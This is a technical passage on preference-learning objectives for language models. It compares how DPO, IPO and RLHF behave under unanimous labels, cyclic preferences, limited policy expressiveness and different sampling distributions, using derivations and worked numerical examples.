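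The log-odds objective gives its largest rewards for differences that comparisons can hardly detect. If Bradley–Terry is true and the hidden scores are what we care about, these differences are real, and a response that wins 99.9% of the time is better than one that wins 99% of the time by about as much as a response that wins 91% of the time is better than one that wins half the time. But the first two are hard to distinguish from a few labels. Given ten labels, a response with a true preference of 99% wins all ten about 90% of the time, and one with a true preference of 99.9% does so about 99% of the time.

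The last row of the table shows the failure. When the preference for $y$ over $y'$ is unanimous, no value of $\tau$ stops the policy from dropping $y'$ altogether, because the gain from doing so is infinite while the KL penalty stays finite.

Azar and colleagues conclude that $\Psi$ should be bounded, and they choose the identity, which gives the IPO objective. Then $\Psi(1)-\Psi(0) = 1$, so no margin can exceed $1/\tau$.

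### Does the diagnosis hold when Bradley–Terry fails?

Proposition 1 assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which real preferences can violate, for instance by being cyclic. DPO's first-order condition shows whether DPO still maximises average log-odds when the model doesn't hold.

Write $s(y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ for the implicit reward, and suppose that we have unlimited labels on pairs whose two members come independently from $\mu$. The DPO loss is then

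$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \mu}\Big[p^*(y \succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big)\Big]$$

Each response contributes to $L$ both as the winner and as the loser of a comparison. Since $p^*(y' \succ y) = 1 - p^*(y \succ y')$ and $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the two contributions combine into

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s(y)} = \mu(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\Big[\sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big) - p^*(y \succ y')\Big]$$

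At a finite optimum this is zero for every response in $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\Big[\sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big)\Big] = p^*(y \succ \mu)$$

The right-hand side is the average win rate of $y$, meaning the probability that it beats a response drawn at random from $\mu$. (A response counts as beating a copy of itself half the time.) The left-hand side is the average win rate that the implicit rewards predict. So DPO only has to match each response's average win rate, not individual preferences.

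The left-hand side is a function $F(s(y))$, where $F$ is strictly increasing and the same for every response, so a response has a higher implicit reward under DPO exactly when it has a higher average win rate. IPO ranks responses in the same way, because $g(y)$ is the average win rate when $\Psi$ is the identity. The two methods differ only in the spacing between implicit rewards, which are $p^*(y \succ \mu)$ plus a constant under IPO and $F^{-1}(p^*(y \succ \mu))$ under DPO.

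Ranking options by average win rate is an old voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry reward learning aggregates different raters' views by this rule, and credits Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results in 2014. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof from the same stationarity condition. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the underlying identity appears in Zermelo's work and was later rediscovered by Bradley, Terry and Ford. The paper also notes that the result assumes infinitely many comparisons and a fully expressive reward function, and that in practice sparse data and generalisation across prompts obscure the rule.

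The response with the highest Borda count can differ from the one that a majority prefers to every alternative. Suppose that three raters in five rank three responses as $a$, $b$, $c$, and the other two rank them as $b$, $c$, $a$. A majority prefers $a$ to each alternative. But every rater prefers $b$ to $c$, so if $\mu$ is uniform, $b$ has an average win rate of 63%, compared with 57% for $a$. Both DPO and IPO therefore give $b$ the highest implicit reward, so switching from one to the other won't help a developer who objects to that outcome.

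The unbounded log-odds reappear in the spacing between implicit rewards. Suppose that a response makes up a negligible part of $\mu$ and that all its rivals have the same implicit reward. Then $F$ is a shifted logistic function, and the response's advantage over its rivals is the log-odds of its average win rate. Raising that win rate from 99% to 99.9% again adds 2.31, and a response that never loses gets an infinite implicit reward. The diagnosis therefore also holds outside Bradley–Terry, except that DPO applies something like the log-odds after averaging over rivals, not before as ΨPO does.

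### Four responses

The order of those two steps can change which response comes out on top. In the AISTATS conference version of their paper, Azar and colleagues give an example with four responses and a uniform reference policy. Each entry is the probability that the response in that row beats the response in that column:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.99 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.01 & 0.5 & 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.75 & 0.75 & 0.75 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

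Among the first three responses, $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_1$. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model fails. Response $y_4$ beats each of the others 75% of the time.

They report that at $\tau = 0.1$ IPO picks $y_4$ as the best response and DPO picks $y_1$. They attribute this to $y_1$ beating $y_2$ with probability 0.99, which "heavily skews the preference" towards $y_1$.

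That doesn't follow from either objective. The rows sum to 1.99, 1.51, 1.75 and 2.75. With $\mu$ uniform, each average win rate is a quarter of the row's sum, so $y_4$ has by far the highest average and DPO must give it the highest implicit reward. The table shows the numerical solution of the first-order condition, shifted so that the implicit rewards average zero, next to the average log-odds that ΨPO would use.

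| | Average win rate (IPO) | Implicit reward (DPO) | Average log-odds | Average log-odds with 0.999 for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.498 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| $y_2$ | 0.378 | −0.54 | −1.15 | −1.73 |
| $y_3$ | 0.438 | −0.28 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| $y_4$ | 0.688 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The log-odds objective also ranks $y_4$ first, by 0.82 to 0.60. At $\tau = 0.1$, the optimal DPO policy produces $y_4$ about 99.98% of the time, and the optimal IPO policy about 78% of the time. The best response is the same under both methods, but the DPO policy is much more concentrated on it.

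Neither changing $\mu$ nor stopping early would make the claim hold. If $y_2$ made up more than about 58% of $\mu$, with the rest split equally, $y_1$ would have the highest average win rate, but IPO would then prefer $y_1$ too. Under plain gradient descent with small steps from the uniform policy, $y_4$ moves ahead of $y_1$ immediately and stays ahead, because whenever the two had equal scores, the gradient would favour $y_4$, which has the higher average win rate.

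The example comes in a part of the paper about sampled preferences, so the published curves may come from a finite dataset. If some pairs appeared much more often than others, the two losses could disagree because of the uneven sample rather than the 0.99. A small sample might also explain the paper's other claim about this matrix, that DPO fails to approach the uniform reference as $\tau$ grows. With unlimited labels, DPO does approach it. The share of $y_4$ falls to about 50% at $\tau = 1$ and about 27% at $\tau = 10$.

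The statement that DPO picks $y_1$ looks like a mistake. Neither the proceedings copy of the paper nor Google DeepMind's page for it, *Understanding Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), includes a correction.

Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 and 0.01 with 0.001 in the matrix produces the effect that they describe, but for the log-odds objective and not for DPO. The average log-odds of $y_1$ rise to 1.18, ahead of $y_4$. ($y_1$ overtakes $y_4$ when the larger entry passes $243/244$, or about 0.996.) At $\tau = 0.1$, the optimal policy for average log-odds now produces $y_1$ about 97% of the time. Under DPO, the implicit reward of $y_1$ only goes from −0.02 to −0.01, and the optimal policy still produces $y_4$ 99.98% of the time.

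If $y_1$ instead beats $y_2$ every time, its average log-odds become infinite, and ΨPO puts all the probability on $y_1$ at any $\tau$, even though $y_1$ loses three times out of four to each of $y_3$ and $y_4$. DPO still ranks $y_4$ first. Its optimum stays finite because the other comparisons still satisfy Ford's condition for finite scores.

When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO and ΨPO with the log-odds are different objectives, and DPO is more robust to a single extreme preference. The argument that one certain preference makes the regularization ineffective at any $\tau$ is exact for ΨPO, but it applies to DPO only if some group of responses never loses to the rest.

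This probably matters little for language models. In the usual dataset each response is compared with only one other, so its average log-odds come from a single comparison. Two responses also can't violate Bradley–Terry, since any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some difference between two scores. On such data Proposition 1 applies to each pair separately, and when the single label makes the observed preference 100%, ΨPO and DPO both push the margin to infinity. The two objectives differ only when raters compare three or more responses to the same prompt with one another.

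### Why might two-stage RLHF escape?

RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels with the same logistic loss. If $\tau$ has no effect in DPO when the labels are unanimous, it should have no effect in RLHF either, yet developers used RLHF for years with a penalty that seemed to work.

RLHF and DPO share an optimal policy whenever a finite reward function minimises the reward-model loss, which Azar and colleagues prove as their Proposition 4. For any reward function $r$, let $\pi_r$ be the optimal policy under the RLHF objective. The implicit reward of $\pi_r$ equals $r$ up to a constant for each prompt, so the DPO loss of $\pi_r$ equals the reward-model loss of $r$. Every policy that gives some probability to everything the reference can produce is $\pi_r$ for some $r$. A reward function therefore minimises the reward-model loss exactly when its optimal policy minimises the DPO loss.

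The four responses above are an example of this. Bradley–Terry fails there, but a finite optimum exists, so RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model would also put $y_4$ first and end up with exactly the DPO policy.

On separable data no finite reward function is best, so the proposition does not apply. A reward model trained to the limit would give the two responses in each unanimous pair infinitely different scores, and no value of $\tau$ could regularise a policy that maximised them. Azar and colleagues therefore describe both RLHF and DPO as prone to over-training despite their regularisation.

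If RLHF does better in practice, it must be because it never reaches this limit. Azar and colleagues argue that developers underfit the reward model. The rewards that best fit the data are infinite, but limited training and explicit regularisation keep the learned rewards finite, so the KL penalty works as intended when the policy trains against them.

For example, suppose reward model training on one pair stops when the chosen response scores 3 points above the rejected one, a predicted preference of about 95%. In stage two the optimal margin is $3/\tau$, or 30 at $\tau = 0.1$. Running PPO for longer brings the policy closer to that margin but not past it. A DPO policy with the same fit also has a margin of 30, but every further training step widens it, because in DPO the policy and the reward model are the same network.

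I think this explains why $\tau$ behaves better in RLHF, but it also shows how little protection RLHF has. The gap of 3 depends on when training stopped and how strongly the developers regularised the network, since nothing in the reward-model loss selects it. The objections to early stopping in DPO therefore also apply here. The gap can still be far too large for a pair on which raters would have split evenly.

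Azar and colleagues don't test the explanation, but they cite earlier work in which regularising the reward function was important to RLHF training. A direct test would train the reward model for longer and longer on the same labels and check whether the policy's distance from the reference grew at a fixed $\tau$. If the explanation is correct, a developer could also keep the finite rewards without reinforcement learning by regressing the policy onto a trained reward model.

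### When else does the equivalence fail?

Later papers propose conditions beyond a finite optimum for DPO and RLHF to agree. These concern the reference policy, the expressiveness of the network and the reach of the penalty.

#### A poor reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence depends on the quality of the reference policy. In their theorem, the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if, for every pair in the data,

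$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} > -\frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\tau}$$

Under this condition, the optimal RLHF policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The condition can fail when the reference strongly favours the rejected response. In the earlier pair, the reference log-probabilities are −42 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one. If 80% of raters prefer the chosen response, the score difference is 1.386. At $\tau = 0.1$ the optimal margin is 13.9, which is enough to overcome the deficit of 2. At $\tau = 1$ the margin is only 1.39, so the optimal RLHF policy still favours the rejected response.

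When the labels come from many raters, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. Its loss on this pair is lowest at $h = 1.386/\tau$, whatever the reference policy. At $\tau = 1$, both methods leave the rejected response more probable than the preferred one.

Yang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their proof assumes the chosen response wins every comparison of the pair. They take the optimal RLHF policy, widen its margin slightly and observe that the DPO loss falls. When every label favours the same response, the loss always falls as the margin widens, whether or not their condition holds. So the proof shows again that the loss has no finite optimum under such labels, and the "only if" part of the theorem doesn't hold for the loss in Proposition 4, which counts labels in both directions. In an appendix they accept that the algebra behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimal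 policy favours.

They are also right that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still prefers the rejected response, because the loss measures improvement over the reference. In training runs on data with 20% to 40% corruption, they tracked the share of pairs in this state. That share rose early in training, and DPO left many pairs just short of the point where the two responses are equally likely.

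They attribute this to a vanishing gradient, but that can only be part of the explanation. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and the reference's deficit is 2, the factor $\sigma(-\tau h)$ that scales the gradient has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.45 by the time the policy closes that deficit. The deficit has to be around 50 before the factor drops below 0.01.

#### A policy that can't express the reward

The proof of Proposition 4 also assumes that the model can represent every policy. A real network cannot, because it has fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO can then go wrong even with unlimited clean labels and a uniform reference policy.

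Its example has three responses with true scores 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ that produces them in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the first response's probability always lowers that of the second, which is the best response. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Bradley–Terry gives the first a 73% chance of winning, and DPO fits this by setting $\tau\theta = 1$. At $\tau = 10$, that means $\theta = 0.1$. The policy then produces the responses 37%, 30% and 33% of the time, and its average score is 0.97, down from the reference policy's 1.

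Two-stage RLHF would do better here. A reward model with a separate score for each response can still learn all three scores from a few comparisons with the second response, if those comparisons have enough labels. Maximising the RLHF objective over the same one-parameter policy then gives $\theta \approx -0.05$. This shifts the policy towards the best response and raises the average score to about 1.02.

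No margin in this example is infinite, so bounding $\Psi$ wouldn't prevent the failure. A squared loss on the same comparisons would also push $\theta$ up, though by less. The example also shows how the average-win-rate result depends on sampling. With equal numbers of comparisons per pair, the second response has the highest average win rate, but this dataset has almost no comparisons that include it, and the policy can't correct for their absence.

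Limited expressiveness can also favour DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares RLHF and DPO when the policy class, the reward model, or both are limited. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class can't contain the optimal policy, RLHF can produce a strictly better policy, and better sampling of the pairs may not close the gap. If only the reward model is limited, DPO can do better. If both are limited, the result depends on which is more limited.

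So neither method is better in general, and these results don't establish which case applies to a given language model. In many RLHF pipelines the reward model is a language model of similar size to the policy, so it isn't obvious that either is weaker.

#### A penalty that covers only the training pairs

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective whose KL penalty covers every possible response. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, show that the same loss follows from a much weaker objective, which penalises only the responses in the dataset. For one prompt with a set $S$ of training responses, that objective is

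$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \tau \sum_{y \in S} \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Setting the derivative to zero for a response in $S$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = r(y) - \lambda - \tau$$

Subtracting this equation for the rejected response from the one for the chosen response cancels $\lambda + \tau$, just as $\tau \log Z$ canceled in the original derivation. This leaves the same relation between reward difference and margin, and therefore the same DPO loss.

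Yet the two objectives have very different optimal policies. The second objective doesn't penalize responses outside $S$, so all the probability that leaves $S$ goes to the unseen response with the highest reward, and $\lambda$ equals that reward. If a training response, chosen or rejected, scores no higher than the best unseen one, its probability falls to at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its value under the reference. Asadi and colleagues suggest that this explains why DPO often lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected responses.

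This doesn't contradict Proposition 4. If $S$ contains every response, the two objectives are identical. But with two responses per prompt, the loss doesn't identify which of the two objectives it came from, so a low DPO loss can't show that the policy is near the RLHF optimum.

The measurements are more reassuring than the theory. Asadi and colleagues ran DPO on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with several values of $\tau$. They estimated the KL divergence from the reference using 32 sampled responses per test prompt and found that it was smaller for larger $\tau$. They suggest this is because DPO puts little pressure on the model to move probability among responses that are very unlike the training pairs. The result also fits the analysis of runs of fixed length, in which a larger $\tau$ keeps the margin narrower because the push fades sooner. Both explanations predict the same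 ordering, so the result can't distinguish between them.

#### Other models of choice

The link between reward and policy doesn't itself require Bradley–Terry. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a broad family of models of human choice, including ones in which a rater may decline to choose, and shows that any valid combination of reward function and loss is compatible with any choice model in this family, even if the loss isn't convex. A developer can therefore use a loss with a bounded margin without giving up a model of how people choose, but the choice model doesn't determine which loss to use.

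## How does the identity choice become a squared loss?

With $\Psi(q) = q$, the reward of a response in ΨPO is its average win rate, $p^*(y \succ \mu)$, which lies between 0 and 1. One could optimise this objective by running RLHF with the average win rate as the reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents IPO in this way, for the case where the rivals come from the reference policy. But this requires estimating the win rates and running reinforcement learning against the estimates, which DPO avoids. Azar and colleagues instead derived a loss that trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

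### From the closed form to a single loss

Write $h_\pi(y,y')$ for the margin of $y$ over $y'$ under a policy $\pi$. The closed form for ΨPO gives the margin of the optimal policy on every pair of responses:

$$h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \frac{p^*(y \succ \mu) - p^*(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}$$

This is a system of equations, one per pair, and only the optimal policy satisfies all of them. To turn the system into something a model can minimise, Azar and colleagues take the error in each equation, square it and average over pairs:

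$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(h_\pi(y,y') - \frac{p^*(y \succ \mu) - p^*(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

An average of squares cannot be negative, and this one is zero at $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ minimises it. It isn't usable yet because it depends on average win rates, which reflect how all raters would judge a response against all its rivals. A preference dataset typically has only one label per pair.

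### Why single labels are enough

Let $I(y,y')$ be the label on a pair: 1 if the rater preferred $y$ and 0 if the rater preferred $y'$. Proposition 3 of Azar and colleagues states that the label can take the place of the difference in win rates. The loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(h_\pi(y,y') - \frac{I(y,y')}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

differs from $L(\pi)$ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy.

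The label is a biased estimate of the quantity it replaces. If two responses are equally good, their win rates differ by 0, but the label averages 1/2. The target for any single pair is therefore wrong even with unlimited labels, and the errors cancel only in the average over all pairs.

To see why they cancel, write $\ell(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, so that $h_\pi(y,y') = \ell(y) - \ell(y')$, and write $w(y)$ for the average win rate of $y$. When we expand the squares, both losses contain the average of $h_\pi^2$ and some terms without $\pi$. Only the cross terms could differ. For the loss with win rates, the cross term is

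$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(y) - \ell(y'))(w(y) - w(y'))\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(y)\,w(y)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(y)]\,\mathbb{E}[w(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(2w(y)-1)\,\ell(y)\big]$$

The last step uses the fact that win rates average 1/2 over $\mu$, since every comparison has one winner and one loser. For the loss with labels, the average label given $y$ is $w(y)$, and the average label given $y'$ is $1 - w(y')$. The cross term is then

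$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(y) - \ell(y'))\,I(y,y')\big] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(y)\,w(y)] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y')\,(1-w(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(2w(y)-1)\,\ell(y)\big]$$

The two agree. Both calculations assume that the responses in a pair are independent draws from $\mu$. Without independence, the average of $\ell(y)\,w(y')$ would not split into a product, and the average label given $y$ would not be the average win rate of $y$.

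### The target for the margin

A preference pair provides two labels, depending on which response comes first: $I(y_w,y_l) = 1$ and $I(y_l,y_w) = 0$. Azar and colleagues use every pair in both orders, which reduces the variance of the loss. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of the margin, so with $h$ for the margin of the chosen response, the two terms average to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

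At $\tau = 0.1$, one order has a target of 10 and the other a target of 0, and the combined target is 5. Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The slope of the squared loss with respect to the margin $h$ is $2h - 1/\tau$, which is negative below the target and positive above it. A training step on a pair whose margin is above the target therefore narrows the margin, which never happens with the logistic loss.

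The margin measures change from the reference policy, so the target for the model's own log-ratio depends on the reference's log-ratio. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the loss to show that $\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}$ should equal the same log-ratio under the reference policy plus $1/(2\tau)$. In the earlier example, the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40, a log-ratio of −2. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is +3, so a model with zero loss gives the chosen response a higher probability. At $\tau = 1$ the target is −1.5, so a model with zero loss still gives the rejected response a higher probability. At $\tau = 0.25$ the target is 0, which makes the two responses equally likely.

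If many raters label the same isolated pair and a fraction $p$ of them prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest at

$$h^* = \frac{p - 1/2}{\tau}$$

With one label per pair, $p$ is 1 for the winner and every pair gets the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes this target as a difference of exactly 1/2 between the implicit rewards of the two responses. Under Bradley–Terry, a score difference of 1/2 means that the better response wins 62% of the time. The target therefore exaggerates true differences smaller than 1/2 and understates larger ones.

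For a simple enough model the loss has an explicit solution. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) considers log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a normalising constant. IPO then becomes ordinary linear regression. Let each row of a matrix $X$ hold the features of a chosen response minus those of the rejected one. With a uniform reference policy, the best weights are

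$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,(X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, provided that the inverse exists. Doubling $\tau$ halves every weight. In the linear version of DPO on separable data, by contrast, the weights go to infinity at every $\tau$.

### When is the optimum unique?

Theorem 2 of Azar and colleagues states that if $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give positive probability to exactly the same responses, then among policies that also cover exactly those responses, $L$ has a single minimum, $\pi^*$, and no other local minima. (If $\mu$ leaves out a response that the reference can produce, many policies share the minimum.)

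The proof gives each response its own score, $s(y)$, and obtains the policy by exponentiating the scores and normalising them. As a function of the scores, the loss is

$$\sum_{y,y'} \mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,\big(s(y) - s(y')\big)^2$$

plus linear and constant terms. This is a bowl that curves upwards in every direction except one: adding the same amount to every score leaves all the differences unchanged. But that shift also leaves the policy unchanged, so only one policy lies at the bottom.

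The theorem assumes unlimited data, but IPO also has a finite optimum on any finite dataset, because its loss is a sum of squares in the scores and such a sum always reaches its minimum at finite scores, whichever responses won. For the logistic loss, Ford's condition requires that however the responses are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. IPO needs only a chain of comparisons linking all the responses for the margins between them to be unique.

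The loss is bowl-shaped when the scores can vary freely. But a transformer's log-probabilities are a complicated function of its weights, so the theorem doesn't rule out bad local minima when the policy is a language model.

### What depends on the sampling distribution?

Proposition 3 requires both responses in a pair to be independent draws from $\mu$, and real datasets often violate this. In the Olmo 3 pairs, for example, one response always comes from a large model and the other from a small one.

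Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, derive a loss for pairs that come from some other distribution. For each pair they draw a third response, $y''$, from $\mu$ and collect two labels, one comparing $y$ with $y''$ and one comparing $y'$ with $y''$. The target for the margin is the difference between these labels divided by $\tau$. The expected gradient is then the same as with the true win rates. If $y$ and $y'$ are instead drawn independently from $\mu$, the loss can be computed without the extra response and extra label per pair, which a standard preference dataset does not contain.

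The ordinary IPO loss still gives finite margins on dependent pairs, but they may not be optimal for the ΨPO objective and can exceed its limit of $1/\tau$. Suppose raters compare each of five ranked responses only with its neighbours, and the higher-ranked one always wins. All four margins between neighbours can reach $1/(2\tau)$ at once, so the margin of the first response over the last is $2/\tau$, twice the limit. Margins can't accumulate this way in the most common format, where each response appears in only one pair.

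Even when the draws are independent, the choice of $\mu$ affects the result. Under Bradley–Terry, the DPO optimum doesn't depend on $\mu$, but the IPO optimum does, because a win rate depends on the rivals. For example, with three responses scored 2, 1 and 0 and $\tau = 0.1$, DPO sets the margin of the first over the second to 10 for any $\mu$ that includes all three. IPO sets it to about 1.5 if nearly all the rivals are the worst response, because the other two usually beat it. If the worst response is rare, the margin is about 2.3.

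In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that for a class of preferences that includes Bradley–Terry, $\mu$ can change the margins but not the order in which IPO ranks the responses. Outside this class, the order can change too. If there is a response that a majority prefers to each alternative, some $\mu$ will make IPO rank it first, but no fixed $\mu$ guarantees this for all preferences. In the earlier example with five raters, IPO ranks $b$ above the majority's choice, $a$, when $\mu$ is uniform. If $c$ instead makes up less than a fifth of the sample, $a$ has the higher average win rate and comes first.

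### Three scalings of the same loss

The preprint that Azar and colleagues posted in November 2023 gives the loss as above. Their conference version multiplies it by $\tau$. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes it as $(\tau h - 1/2)^2$, which is the preprint's loss multiplied by $\tau^2$. All three have their minimum at $h = 1/(2\tau)$, but their gradients differ in size. The table gives the slope of each with respect to the margin at the start of training, when $h = 0$.

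| Loss | Slope at $h = 0$ | At $\tau = 0.1$ | At $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, preprint: $(h - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$ | $-1/\tau$ | −10 | −1 |
| IPO, conference version: $\tau(h - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$ | $-1$ | −1 | −1 |
| IPO, survey: $(\tau h - \frac{1}{2})^2$ | $-\tau$ | −0.1 | −1 |
| DPO: $-\log\sigma(\tau h)$ | $-\tau/2$ | −0.05 | −0.5 |

At $\tau = 0.1$, the initial gradient of the preprint's form is 200 times as large as DPO's, so under plain gradient descent a learning rate that suits one could be useless for the other. Adam and similar optimisers largely cancel the effect of constant factors in the loss, but the scaling still matters if the trainer clips large gradients or adds another term to the loss.

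The conference version's scaling also makes the loss easier to interpret. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, expand the square in their implementation and drop the terms that don't affect training. In terms of the margin, what remains is

$$-h + \tau h^2$$

The first term rewards a wider margin at a constant rate. The second is a penalty on the squared margins of the training pairs, weighted by $\tau$, so it grows faster than the reward. This penalty has no counterpart in DPO, and it differs from the KL divergence in the RLHF objective, which is computed on samples from the policy.

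Training time matters much less as a result. Take the earlier example of two responses with free scores, trained by gradient descent with very small steps. With the conference version of the loss, the margin is

$$h(t) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\left(1 - e^{-4\tau t}\right)$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, the IPO margin is 4.9 at $t = 10$ and 5.0 from then on. The DPO margin is 29 at $t = 1{,}000$ and still growing.

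### DPO and IPO on two responses

The methods are simplest to compare with two responses, a uniform reference policy and unlimited labels. Let a fraction $p$ of raters prefer the first response. If $\mu$ is uniform, the responses have average win rates of $1/4 + p/2$ and $3/4 - p/2$. These differ by $p - 1/2$, so the IPO margin is $(p-1/2)/\tau$, while the DPO margin is $\mathrm{logit}(p)/\tau$. The table also shows how often each optimal policy produces the first response.

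| $\tau$ | $p$ | DPO margin | DPO share | IPO margin | IPO share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 13.9 | 99.9999% | 3.0 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 46.0 | over 99.9999% | 4.9 | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | ∞ | 100% | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 0.30 | 57% |
| 1 | 99% | 4.60 | 99% | 0.49 | 62% |
| 1 | 100% | ∞ | 100% | 0.50 | 62% |

When all raters prefer the first response, the IPO policy chooses it with probability $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which falls to 51% at $\tau = 10$ and approaches the reference's 50% as $\tau$ grows. Azar and colleagues use this case to show that $\tau$ once again controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

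A bounded margin can still be large. At $\tau = 0.1$, a margin of 5 makes the odds between the responses 148 times as high as under the reference policy. IPO mostly changes the effect of the last few raters. Going from 99% to 100% agreement adds 0.1 to the IPO margin at this $\tau$, whereas the DPO margin becomes infinite. The error from a single label is therefore limited. If 80% of raters prefer the first response, the right IPO margin at $\tau = 0.1$ is 3. With only one label, the margin is 5, or −5 if the rater is in the minority.

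#### Equal τ does not mean equal strength

At $\tau = 1$ and $p = 80\%$, the DPO margin in the table is more than four times as wide as the IPO margin. This difference comes from the units, since IPO's reward is a probability and DPO's is a log-odds score, so it doesn't show that IPO regularises more strongly where both optima are finite. Near an even split, $\mathrm{logit}(p)$ is about $4(p - 1/2)$, so DPO needs a $\tau$ about four times as large to produce the same margin. The factor is 4.6 at 80% agreement, 5.5 at 90% and 9.4 at 99%, and no finite factor is enough when the labels are unanimous.

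The tuning runs of Calandriello and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a model with 770 million parameters to summarise articles, using online versions of IPO and DPO in which the current policy writes the pairs and a separate preference model estimates the probability that each response wins. They trained on these probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, so the DPO optimum on a pair was finite too. The best $\tau$ among 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. If the preference model gives a response an 80% chance of winning, these settings imply margins on an isolated pair of 0.30 for IPO and 0.28 for DPO. The grid is coarse, so the close match may be partly luck.

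They also found that the two methods behaved similarly at small $\tau$, but that IPO's score fell much faster as $\tau$ increased. They attribute this to stronger regularisation in IPO. The difference in units would produce the same pattern, because at equal $\tau$ an IPO policy is much closer to the reference. This makes comparisons at a shared $\tau$ hard to interpret. A fair comparison would tune $\tau$ separately for each method, or compare policies at the same measured distance from the reference.

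### Experiments with three responses

Azar and colleagues tested the losses on small datasets without prompts. The policy had one free score for each of three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, drawing batches of nine preferences with replacement. They repeated every run with 10 random seeds.

#### A strict order and a cycle

If raters compare each pair of the three responses once, the result is, up to renaming, one of the two datasets from the discussion of Ford's condition. D1 is the strict order, with $a$ first and $c$ last, and D2 is the cycle. When Azar and colleagues trained on D1, DPO converged to producing only $a$ at every $\tau$ they tried, while IPO still produced all three responses when $\tau$ was large.

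The IPO result is easy to check by hand. The loss asks for a margin of $1/(2\tau)$ on all three pairs, which is impossible, because the margin of $a$ over $c$ is the sum of the other two. Setting the derivatives of the squared errors to zero gives each response a log-ratio to the reference equal to its wins minus its losses, divided by $6\tau$, up to a shared constant. Response $a$ has two wins and no losses, so it gets $1/(3\tau)$. Response $b$ gets 0 and $c$ gets $-1/(3\tau)$. The margins between neighbours are $1/(3\tau)$, below the target, and the margin of $a$ over $c$ is $2/(3\tau)$, above it. With a uniform reference policy, the probabilities are:

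| $\tau$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

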